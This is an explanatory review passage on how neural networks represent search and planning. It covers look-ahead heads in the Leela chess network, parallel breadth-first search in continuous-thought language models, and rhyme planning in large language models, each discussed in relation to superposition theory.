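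The scores summarise behaviour, so their consistency doesn't show that the network stores a value for each object, which would be closer to an objective than a location is. A network could produce the same choices with a single value in its activations, with several competing circuits like those proposed for the mouse, or with preferences built entirely into its weights. Brown and Young predict the choices with a model that has a few hidden variables, but they fit this model to the agents' behaviour, not to their activations.

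## Look-ahead in a chess network

Asking where a network stores its search assumes that the search is distinct enough from the rest of the computation. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that it usually isn't, and that networks are more likely to solve planning problems with a messy set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that only partly resemble search. A strong chess network is a good test of this claim because nobody trained it to demonstrate planning. In some positions it does look several moves ahead, and researchers have found a few of the parts responsible. But they located these parts by board square and attention head, which doesn't show whether look-ahead has its own dimensions.

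### Why there might be no distinct search

A feed-forward network passes its input through each layer once, whereas search algorithms repeat the same steps. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, which many chess and Go programs use, repeatedly extends and evaluates possible continuations. A recurrent network like the Sokoban player can reuse its weights to do this, but a feed-forward network would need a separate copy of the procedure in every layer that ran it. It also has few layers, and a network that used n of them for n steps of tree search would probably play worse than one that used them for heuristics.

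The researchers also argue that if superposition lets a layer do many things at once, an efficient network should take several steps together, or compress them into shortcuts that miss a few unusual cases. They compare the result to a grandmaster who has one second to choose a move and calculates little in that time, relying on instincts shaped by years of slow calculation. They allow for something in between as well, in which one layer proposes moves and a later layer evaluates them.

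NicholasKees and janus raise the same problem with copying, since a network that needs an evaluation function at five points has to learn it five times. Chess also illustrates their argument that compression would hide a search. Masters memorise positions from real games better than novices because they treat groups of pieces as single units, but this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. So the masters' concepts must leave out most possible arrangements, which makes a search over them much smaller. Some of these concepts, such as a pin (a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one), aren't tied to particular squares, so a probe for future moves might miss a search that used them.

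NicholasKees and janus also give a reason to expect search to be distinct from the rest of the network. A network whose parts interact through only a few variables is less likely to break when one part changes, so training may favour separate modules.

A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* objected that its argument undermines itself, because if superposition lets a layer do so much at once, the network has room for a copy of the search in every layer, especially if the search helps with many tasks. One of the researchers replied that copying a layer still seemed a poor use of space, but said he was very uncertain. The constructions for shared neurons suggest that both could be right, since copies of a search would take little space if the network used them only occasionally, but much more if they ran on every input and picked up errors at each layer.

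To test their view, the researchers predicted that networks trained on mazes, chess or the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit) will use heuristics rather than a procedure that repeats itself. They also expect a language model such as GPT-3 to use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could play both. The commenter disagreed about the knapsack problem, expecting a network with enough layers to learn the standard step-by-step solution. One of the researchers said that finding this would change his view quite a bit. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, small networks tested on whether points in a graph are connected did learn to search when they had the right training data, which counts against the general form of the prediction.

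### The network and the puzzles

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network without the tree search. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a single pass. It learned to predict the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network, so training pushed it to match in one pass what a search had found by visiting many positions. A bot using a slightly smaller network of this kind, without any search, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

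The network is a transformer, the architecture that most language models use. It keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each of the 64 squares of the board, and each vector has 768 numbers. Attention heads move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes an attention entry, a number that sets how much one square's vector receives from the other's. The network has 15 layers with 24 heads each, and about 109 million weights. It computes a move's score from only the vectors of the square where the piece starts and the target square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would represent future moves on their start and target squares too.

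To find positions in which simple heuristics fail, they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation, and compared the network with a much weaker one of 390,000 weights. They kept only the puzzles in which the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10% and the strong network gave each at least 50%. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the continuation would be close to forced.

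This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The experiments therefore show what the network can do in sharp tactical positions, but not how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game.

### Following a future move through the network

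Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the starting player's second. To find out which squares the network relies on, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For each puzzle they made a corrupted version by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that made the strong network rate the winning move as bad but hardly affected the weak network. They then ran the strong network on the original puzzle, replacing one square's vector at one layer with the vector from the corrupted version.

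In the early layers, the square that differed between the two versions mattered most, and in the late layers the target square of the first move did. In the middle layers, the target square of the third move became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is its probability) by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

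They next patched the heads one at a time. Head L12H12, in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. It often carries information from the target square of the third move to that of the first, where the network needs it to choose its current move. In 29.8% of puzzles, the entry linking these two squares was the largest of the head's 4,096 attention entries. Setting this entry to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

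Jenner and colleagues also found other heads whose attention resembles the moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly over the layers. If the third move would put a rook on h4, for example, the rook heads could compute which squares it would attack from there. To test this, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's target square, except to the square the piece would come from. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer continuations. Doing the same to heads for other pieces, or to a random square, had little effect.

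Many layers contain heads that do nearly the same thing, which is close to the copying that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes as wasteful. The copies may be worthwhile because the operation is simple and useful for more than look-ahead. For example, a knight head can also find threats already on the board.

The researchers also trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. The probe compares the vector of the first move's target square with the vectors of all the squares and picks the best match. After layer 12 it chose correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. The patching and the edits to attention show that the network also uses this information.

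Jenner and colleagues say they don't know the exact algorithm the network uses. They also followed only the best line of play in each puzzle, so their results show that the network looks ahead but not that it compares plans, which learned search requires.

### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined both questions in the same network. Probes could predict the fifth move and, much less accurately, the seventh, which seems to be near the limit. The mechanism depended on which moves landed on the same square. L12H12 was important in three-move puzzles where the first two moves shared a target square and the third landed elsewhere. When no other move landed on the first move's target square, no single head stood out.

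In longer puzzles, L12H12 responded to the same pattern whether it occurred early or late in the line, so one head seems to handle several depths of look-ahead at once. A transformer can do this easily because it applies each head to every pair of squares. The network can't run a head twice in a row, but it can reuse the head on different parts of the board. The argument against modules doesn't account for this kind of reuse.

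To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which it split its probability about evenly between two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Patching the third move's target square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This is the best evidence that the network weighs competing plans. L12H12 also seemed to carry information back along each line separately. Cruz cautions that the experiments can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. This difficulty leads *searching for searching for search* to conclude that looking for search inside networks raises so many conceptual problems that it may not be worth pursuing.

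The results support part of the argument for heuristics. Head L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more when it doesn't, which looks more like a collection of specialised tricks than a single general algorithm. But the parts are distinct enough for researchers to find, and the effect of zeroing a single attention entry is hard to reconcile with a search spread indistinguishably through the network.

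They also give reason to doubt the assumption that a search would be active on most inputs. Even among puzzles chosen because they seem to need look-ahead, removing the main connection in L12H12 had a large effect in only a minority of them. Other heads may have compensated in the rest, so this doesn't show how often the network looks ahead. But if each part of the look-ahead is needed only in certain positions, the theory favours having that part share neurons and dimensions with other computations.

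### Solutions that the network discards

The network sometimes finds the right move and then plays another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose if it skipped the layers after a given one. Under criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles that a middle layer solved but the final output got wrong, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

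Look-ahead still worked in the discarded solutions. Zeroing the same entry in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Some of this gap may come from the puzzles, because probes on a network with random weights were also less accurate on them. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the switch to a wrong move usually happened in the neurons of the final layer.

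The discarded moves were mostly aggressive. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, and the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They estimated the direction that would most strengthen the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and lost 129 that it had solved before. Pushes in random directions helped less. But the push was half as long as the average activation, so it may have disturbed many features besides the preference for safety.

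This matters for anyone looking for the objective of a search. The network has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of these puzzles it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. So the network can evaluate the outcome correctly and still choose a move on other grounds. It wasn't trained to choose these wrong moves either. When the researchers ran the tree search that generates the training targets, the search put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Like the mouse that ran to the corner, the network probably learned a habit that worked on its training data and fails elsewhere, and finding the look-ahead heads would not have revealed that habit.

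Under the logit lens, the ranking of moves in the chess network's middle layers had almost no correlation with the final ranking. The rating of the moves it would play rose from about 350 at the input to 1,117 after layer 11, then to 2,268 at the end. Much of the computation that determines the final move therefore comes late, whereas NicholasKees and janus suggested that transformers find candidate solutions early and refine them over the remaining layers. The look-ahead experiments therefore explain only part of how the network chooses a move.

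### Squares, heads and directions

These studies locate look-ahead on particular squares and in particular heads. Superposition theory is about something else, the directions within a vector.

The network stores information by square because its architecture gives each square its own vector. A feature on h4 therefore can't directly interfere with one on g6, however the network was trained. Interference can arise only among features on the same square, whose 768 numbers have to represent the piece there, the pieces that attack it, the moves that might end there and any other information the network uses about that square. Activation patching replaces all 768 numbers at once, so it can show that a square holds information about the third move, but not whether that information has a dedicated dimension.

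Finding an attention head identifies part of the search procedure but doesn't settle how the network stores the search state. The head L12H12 copies information between squares through a 32-dimensional bottleneck, so anything it passes on about the third move has to fit into 32 of the 768 dimensions. Other features could still overlap with those dimensions. The head also seems to have other uses. In puzzles where the first two moves have different target squares, zeroing the one attention entry that carries look-ahead did less damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries.

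The probe of Jenner and colleagues also compares vectors through 32 learned directions, and it could succeed under at least two storage schemes. The network might mark the future move's target square with one direction meaning "a future move lands here". Or it might write the address of that square into the vector of the first move's target square. Sixty-four addresses can't all be at right angles in 32 dimensions, but they fit as 32 pairs of opposites, which gives each address a capacity of 1/2. The addresses would then be in superposition, although the marker in the first scheme need not be.

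The theory gives some reason to expect look-ahead features to share dimensions. The third move lands on one square of 64, so a feature marking its destination would be active on a given square at most about 1.6% of the time. The two-feature calculation for toy networks implies that such a feature should share a dimension unless it is more than 127 times as important as the other feature. The Sokoban network had enough spare channels that it did not need to share them, but a chess network has much more to represent about each square.

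Researchers have begun to examine the directions. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of game trajectories and extracted concepts related to the agents' plans, but judged them mainly by inspection. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer version of Leela. They approximated its neurons and attention heads with large dictionaries of features, only a few of which are active on any square. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to one thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features that replaced the neurons scored 4.15, those that replaced the heads scored 3.73, and the original neurons scored 2.05.

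The researchers then checked some features against rules. In the table below, precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its label, and recall is the share of matching cases in which the feature was active.

| What the feature seems to mean | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight stands here | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's pawns can capture a piece here | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
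| The preferred move starts here | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| The preferred move lands here | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| The position is nearly won | 14 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| The position is nearly lost | 14 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

The features for nearly won and nearly lost positions are active across the whole board. They resemble the pairs of opposite dense directions in language models, so they may be two halves of one quantity. A running score is the part of a search most likely to have its own dimension. However, these features describe the position as a whole, and nobody has shown that the network uses them to compare candidate lines.

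Lin and colleagues also traced which features supported each candidate move. In one position, the network gave 28.8% to an immediate checkmate, 35.8% to a pawn capture and 26.1% to another capture by the queen. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel, and in the later layers the information for each move gathered on that move's starting and target squares. Some of the work was spread over layers. For example, the dictionaries contain features for bishop moves in both layer 7 and layer 8, and Lin and colleagues describe how the network passes on information about the bishop as superposition across layers. This again looks like the partial copying that a feed-forward network would need.

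Lin and colleagues assumed superposition when they chose their method, so these results don't prove that the look-ahead is in superposition. A large dictionary can yield readable features even if each feature has its own dimension in the network, and the low scores for single neurons could mean only that the features don't line up with neurons. The dictionary can also split one network feature among several entries, which is how Lin and colleagues explain the low recall of some features. The number of entries is therefore not a count of the features the network stores in its 768 dimensions.

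The method carries over to other chess networks. *Chessformer* (2026) reports a similar dictionary of 8,192 features for a network called Maia-3, in which each activation also belongs to a particular square. The researchers annotated the first 20 features from each layer, an approximately unbiased sample, and found many of them easy to interpret. Such features show what the network represents on a square, but it takes a separate measurement to determine whether a planned move shares its direction with the other things represented there.

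## Parallel search held in a single thought vector

The chess network looks ahead in a single pass. A language model can instead spread a search over many passes, and some researchers claim that models trained to do this hold all their candidates in one vector, "in superposition". This is the only case so far where researchers say the search state itself is in superposition. But in the small networks with the strongest evidence, every candidate could have its own dimension, and "superposition" there means something else. Larger models show little sign of searching this way.

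### Thoughts that are never written down

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each input token into a vector called an embedding, and it picks the next token using the vector its last layer produces, called the hidden state. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer and reads each written token back in. It adds only one token to the text at a time, whatever else the hidden state contained.

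Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut (chain of continuous thought), a method in which the model feeds its hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. They argue that one of these continuous thoughts can encode several possible next steps, which would allow breadth-first search, examining everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on.

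In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) worked out how this could happen in a task called graph reachability. The prompt lists the one-way edges of a graph, then names two candidate nodes and a starting node, the root. Exactly one candidate is reachable from the root, and the model has to say which.

### One vector for all the nodes reached

Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task by giving weights that do it. After c steps, its continuous thought is

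t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v

where V_c is the set of nodes reachable within c steps, u_v is the embedding of node v, and the sum runs over V_c. The embeddings all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

Each edge in the prompt ends with a marker. Attention heads in the first layer copy the edge's source and target nodes into separate blocks of the marker's vector. In the second layer, one head takes the dot product of the current thought with the source node stored at each marker. The result is positive if the thought contains that source and zero otherwise. The head then adds the targets of the matching edges to the thought. Attention is never exactly zero, so the head also adds small amounts of other nodes. The neurons that follow remove any node whose weight is below 1/(4n), where n is the number of nodes in the graph, and give the rest equal weight.

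A small example has eight nodes and seven edges: R→A, R→B, A→C, B→C, B→D, D→G and X→Y. The root is R and the candidates are G and Y.

| Step | New edges that match | Nodes in the thought | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | R | 1 |
| 1 | R→A, R→B | R, A, B | 0.58 |
| 2 | A→C, B→C, B→D | R, A, B, C, D | 0.45 |
| 3 | D→G | R, A, B, C, D, G | 0.41 |

The network answers by adding the two candidates to the final set. G now counts twice and every other node at most once, so the network outputs G.

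A model that writes its steps has to choose between A and B immediately. If it picks A, it reaches C, a dead end, and must go back. A model using continuous thoughts needs at most as many steps as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the best known method using written steps takes on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of nodes. Nobody has proved that written steps need that many, and Zhu and colleagues leave the question open.

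The neurons that equalise the weights do important work. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, a follow-up on how training produces this search, analyse a simpler network without them. There the new weight of node v is

β_v = λ_v + μ · Σ λ_u

where λ_v is its old weight, the sum runs over the reached nodes with an edge to v, and μ is the strength with which the head responds to a match. If μ is 1 and R starts with weight 1, then after three steps C has weight 6, because several routes lead to it, while G has weight 1. The network can still answer correctly by adding an extra amount to both candidates, but here that amount must exceed 5, or C will beat G.

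### What trained networks put in the vector

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch on graphs averaging 23 nodes and 36 edges, with solutions three or four steps long. They trained it in stages, teaching it at stage i to produce i thoughts and then name the ith node on a single correct path. It solved nearly all the test problems, where guessing would solve 50%. The same network with written steps solved about 75%, no better than with no steps. A 12-layer network with written steps solved 83%.

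The researchers then took the dot product of each thought with the embedding of every node. The table shows the results for nested groups of nodes, averaged over three training runs. For the nth thought, frontier nodes are the reachable nodes exactly n steps from the root, and path nodes are the frontier nodes that lead to the answer.

| Nodes | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
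| Not yet reachable | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Reachable | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Frontier | 5.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| On the path to the answer | 6.6 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 9.3 |

The thoughts separate reachable nodes from unreachable ones, as the construction predicts. But the construction weights all reached nodes equally, whereas the trained network puts more and more weight on one. By the fourth thought, the path node has a value of 9.3 and the frontier averages 2.2, so the search has largely narrowed to one answer.

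The network's thoughts still favoured the path when the researchers trained it to name a random frontier node instead of showing it the path, and it was about as accurate. The preference therefore probably doesn't come from always seeing the path in training. The researchers don't explain it, but the network may compare nodes with the two candidates earlier than the construction does, which would bring the objective into the search before the final step.

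The follow-up offers a reason why training on a single path produces a sum of many nodes. If μ is too small, the network can't distinguish matching edges from others. If it is too large, nodes with many incoming edges outweigh the rest, including the node on the correct path. Under simplifying assumptions, Zhu and colleagues prove that μ rises and then levels off whenever the correct node has fewer incoming edges from reached nodes than some other node. In their experiment, a stand-in for μ levelled off after about 125 rounds of training. Once the network had learned to extend the first two thoughts, it could extend the third and fourth without having been trained to. The finished network solved 96.2% of test problems.

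This reuse is possible because the procedure stays fixed while the state changes. The attention weights contain the rule "find edges whose source is in the thought and add their targets", and the network applies it at every step, to any graph. This avoids the copying between layers that a search within one pass would need.

### Two meanings of superposition

Zhu and colleagues borrow the word "superposition" from quantum mechanics and use it for a thought that is a sum of several active items. This differs from storing more features than there are dimensions, because a vector with two active features is a sum even if each feature has its own dimensions.

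Whether the first meaning implies the second depends on the vector's width, d, and the number of nodes that could ever appear, N, not on how many are in the current sum. If N is at most d, every node can have its own dimension. The construction does this, so each node has a capacity of 1. If N is greater than d, some directions must overlap, and a sum of nodes will generally be a sum of overlapping features.

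The trained networks were 768 dimensions wide, and a later study of similar networks used a vocabulary of 40 tokens. With that vocabulary, the construction's three separate blocks would take up 120 of the 768 dimensions, so these networks did not need superposition in the second sense. The language model QwQ-32B, by contrast, has 151,643 tokens and 5,120 dimensions, so the average capacity of a token can be at most 0.034. A thought that summed several of its tokens would be in superposition in both senses.

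As with plans in chess, there would be far more items to store if each item were a whole sequence. With 23 nodes, there are 175,560 possible sequences of four different nodes after the root, so storing them would need superposition even at a width of 768. Reachability doesn't require storing sequences, because the set of nodes reached is enough to continue the search.

### How many items one vector can hold

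When every node has its own dimension, the vector can hold all of them at once, as long as the weights stay large enough to distinguish from noise. When directions overlap, there is a limit. The following rough estimate is not from the papers. Suppose the N possible items have random directions and the thought is the sum of k of them, each with weight 1. The dot product with an absent item should be zero, but the k overlaps add up to an error of typical size √(k/d). Among all N items, the largest error is about √(2k·ln N / d). To keep it below 1/2, halfway between absent and present, the vector can hold at most about

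k = d / (8 · ln N)

items. With 768 dimensions and 10,000 possible items, that is about 10. With the width and vocabulary of QwQ-32B, it is about 54. Training could do better by separating the directions of items that tend to appear together.

Unequal weights lower the limit. If the six weights in the example graph are not equalised, their squares add up to 65 rather than 6, so a network with overlapping directions would need to be about 11 times as wide to read G reliably.

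Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, measured how accuracy depends on width. They trained two-layer networks from scratch on graphs of about 28 nodes, then tested them with and without their continuous thoughts.

| Width | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.9% | 62.3% |
| 128 | 67.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 75.4% | 27.2% |
| 384 | 91.6% | 57.8% |
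| 768 | 96.7% | 32.0% |

Thoughts with up to 128 dimensions barely helped. The researchers put the theoretical minimum at around 28 dimensions, so the networks needed more than ten times that to work well. Training doesn't seem to compress the search state into fewer dimensions easily, possibly because the many nodes active in the same thought interfere with each other.

Another possibility is that the networks don't use right angles even when they could. For 40 tokens in random directions, the estimate above gives room for about 2 items at a width of 64, 9 at 256 and 13 at 384, which is roughly where accuracy rises. The networks may also need the room for other information.

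### Larger models and shortcuts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also looked for parallel search in larger models and mostly didn't find it. They first tested Soft Thinking, which requires no training. At each step, the model's next input is a mixture of token embeddings, weighted by the probability it assigns to each token. In QwQ-32B, replacing the mixture with its single most likely token hardly changed the model's hidden states (their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means identical directions). This is partly because the mixtures were already close to a single token. But mixtures of up to 15 equally weighted tokens also collapsed towards one token in the middle layers. A 70-billion-weight model gave similar results with the ordinary mixtures.

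The researchers attribute the collapse to ordinary language-model training, which rewards committing to one next token. They fed equal mixtures to Pythia-1B, a smaller model with saved copies from different stages of training, and found that the collapse in its last layers grew gradually during training. A copy with random weights showed no collapse.

Training models to use continuous thoughts did not fix this in a test on four pretrained models. The researchers applied Coconut to models with 124 million to 1.7 billion weights, on graph problems like those of Zhu and colleagues. The models solved 93% to 100% of the problems, but removing their thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In GPT-2, the smallest, the thoughts pointed to the final answer from the first step and showed no sign of the intermediate nodes. GPT-2 had apparently found the answer while processing the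 question, and the thoughts only repeated it.

Networks trained from scratch behaved differently. A two-layer network's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without its thoughts, and the thoughts gave weight to several neighbouring nodes at once. The paper concludes that adding layers doesn't lead such networks to take shortcuts, but its own repeated runs cast doubt on this. Over three runs, the thoughts added 65 points of accuracy in two-layer networks but only 15 to 17 points in networks with 8 or 12 layers, and the 12-layer results varied very widely. Deeper networks may be able to do more of the search before the first thought.

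In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared four training methods on GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion weights, and found similar shortcuts. On the graph problems, three of the four methods were almost as accurate without continuous thoughts. When the researchers added random noise about a hundred times the size of a thought, Coconut with the Llama model still got about 20% of school maths problems right, compared with 34% without the noise.

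They did find that a single thought could encode several candidates for a step. But the models dropped some candidates before exploring them properly, so this wasn't a true breadth-first search. Training methods that tied each thought closely to a written step reduced the shortcuts, but the thoughts then held fewer alternatives. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports a related failure in four models that reason about images. In every test, replacing the continuous thoughts with at least one uninformative substitute left accuracy roughly the same.

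In *MUX*, Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this trade-off by training each thought to match a weighted sum of all the tokens in one written reasoning step. With equal weights, the sum would show which tokens occurred but not their order. They prove that the order can be recovered exactly if no two different sets of positions have the same total weight. Weights that halve at each position satisfy this condition, but the twentieth token would then have a weight of only about a millionth.

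The sum has one dimension for each token in the vocabulary, so the tokens share no dimensions there. They still have to share dimensions in the narrower hidden state from which the model predicts the sum. Suleymanzade and colleagues also prove that one such thought can carry out a full step of breadth-first search. They report better results than other continuous-thought methods in 32 mathematical tests, and better results than strong baselines on two search benchmarks. But good scores alone can't show that a trained model uses these thoughts for parallel search, as the graph problems demonstrated.

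## Plans and active thoughts in large language models

The larger models in the graph experiments seldom used continuous thoughts to search, but language models can also plan while writing ordinary text. The clearest examples are in rhyming verse, where a model sometimes picks the last word of a line before writing the rest. Planned words are sparse features, which a model should, in theory, store in superposition. In recent Claude models, they also appear in the J-space, a small set of active concepts that the model reasons with. The evidence suggests that the J-space shares its dimensions with everything else, rather than having dimensions reserved for thinking, and that it stands out because so much of the network responds to it.

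### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete a rhyming couplet. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it improvised, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

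To trace the word "rabbit" back to its causes, the researchers built a stand-in for the model's neurons called a cross-layer transcoder. It is a dictionary of features like those built for the chess network, but with 30 million entries. For each prompt, they kept the model's own attention patterns and added a correction for the dictionary's errors. They then worked backwards from the output to see which features had contributed to it.

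Several important features were active on the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. Features on the word "it" activated features for rhyming with "it", which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the line.

The account above describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested it on the model itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the likely last word only when they intervened at the newline. The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features had helped produce "like", and suppressing them led the model to choose wording that suited "habit" instead. When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

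Some of these successes broke the rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "fall", the model wrote a line ending in "green". The model therefore doesn't seem to check a planned word against the rhyme later, and the rhyme probably affects only its choice of candidates. One of the listed successes ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", so the injected feature may carry the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

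It is less clear whether this counts as learned search. The model activates more than one candidate and ends up with one, but the experiments don't show how it evaluates them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Why a planned word is a sparse feature

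The "green" feature is active wherever a text mentions green, even misspelled, so the model seems to represent a planned word with the same feature it uses to read that word. Position can distinguish the two uses, since a "rabbit" feature active on a newline, with no rabbit in the text so far, probably concerns what comes next. The model therefore doesn't need a second full set of features for planned words, although it has separate "say rabbit" features for the moment of output.

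As in the Sokoban network, plans are therefore made of rare features even if the model plans constantly. A "rabbit" feature is needed only when the text mentions rabbits or is heading towards one. If it were active on one token in 10,000, the two-feature calculation for toy networks implies that it should share a dimension with another feature unless it were 19,999 times as important as that feature.

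Other open models, like QwQ-32B, have too many tokens for each to have its own dimension. According to *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), Gemma-3-27B has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens and a width of 5,376. This limits the average capacity of a token to 0.021. For Llama-3.1-70B, whose size is given in the same paper, the limit is 0.064.

As with the chess dictionaries, these features don't prove superposition, because Lindsey and colleagues assumed it when they chose their method. The poetry experiments also don't measure how much the directions for "rabbit" and "habit" overlap, although both were active at once. Some overlap might do little harm here, since both words would end the line with the same sound.

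### What a probe finds and what the model uses

Ma and Rui distinguish two claims about a position. It holds a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can predict the rhyme from it much better than from other positions. It is a *causally active planning site* if replacing its activations with those from a different rhyme makes the model write that rhyme instead. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights.

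Each model completed 1,200 couplets, and a linear probe was trained on 1,000 of them to predict the last word from a single vector. The last word comes on average about eight tokens after the newline. In ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, a probe on the newline did far better, and also beat probes on the first words of the second line. This advantage grew with model size. In Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest, while in the other two families it was clear only in large models.

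The newline might hold this information without the model using it, because attention could have copied over details of the previous word. Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching, as Jenner and colleagues did with the chess network. They ran a model on a first line ending in, say, "fright", replaced the activations at one position with those from a line ending in "fear", and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often it did when they replaced the activations in every layer at that position.

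| Model | Replacing the last word of line 1 | Replacing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models with a causal site at the newline. In Gemma, the last word of the first line controls the rhyme up to about layer 30, and the newline controls it after that. In the other models, the rhyme still depends on that word, even when a probe can read the rhyme from the newline. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

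Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information to the newline. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, unlike replacing head L12H12 in the chess network. Replacing the outputs of all five switched the rhyme in 46% of attempts, and a stricter test that changed only what the heads read from the rhyme word switched it in 57%. Replacing the newline's whole vector at the best layer switched it in 63%. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the uncertainty range for the last is 48% to 78%. A separate test, which added the average difference between two rhymes to the activations, used far more prompts and found the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

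The patching test counts any word with the new rhyme as a success, so the newline in Gemma-3-27B may hold only the sound the line must end on, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found particular candidate words. A required sound is closer to a search's objective than to its state. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that the newline might influence the output only when its contents are artificially replaced.

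Most studies of smaller models find that intervening at the newline doesn't change the rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that adding the feature for a rhyme word worked best at the last token before generation in 95 of 136 pairs, and did nothing at the newline. It also reports a "dedicated" feature for every rhyme word, which means that each word has a separate feature, not necessarily its own dimension. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested small open models with 444 pairs of rhymes and 8,640 written lines. None of the directions found changed the rhyme when applied at the newline, at any strength, but the same directions did change it when applied where the model produced the word.

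Other evidence suggests that small models do some planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) finds signs of planning even in the smallest models it covers, though weaker than in larger ones, and changes the planned rhyme by adding average differences in activations. Ma and Rui note that the paper locates the plan at the last word of the first line in most open models up to 30 billion weights. This fits the table and means that a model can prepare for a rhyme without a plan at the newline.

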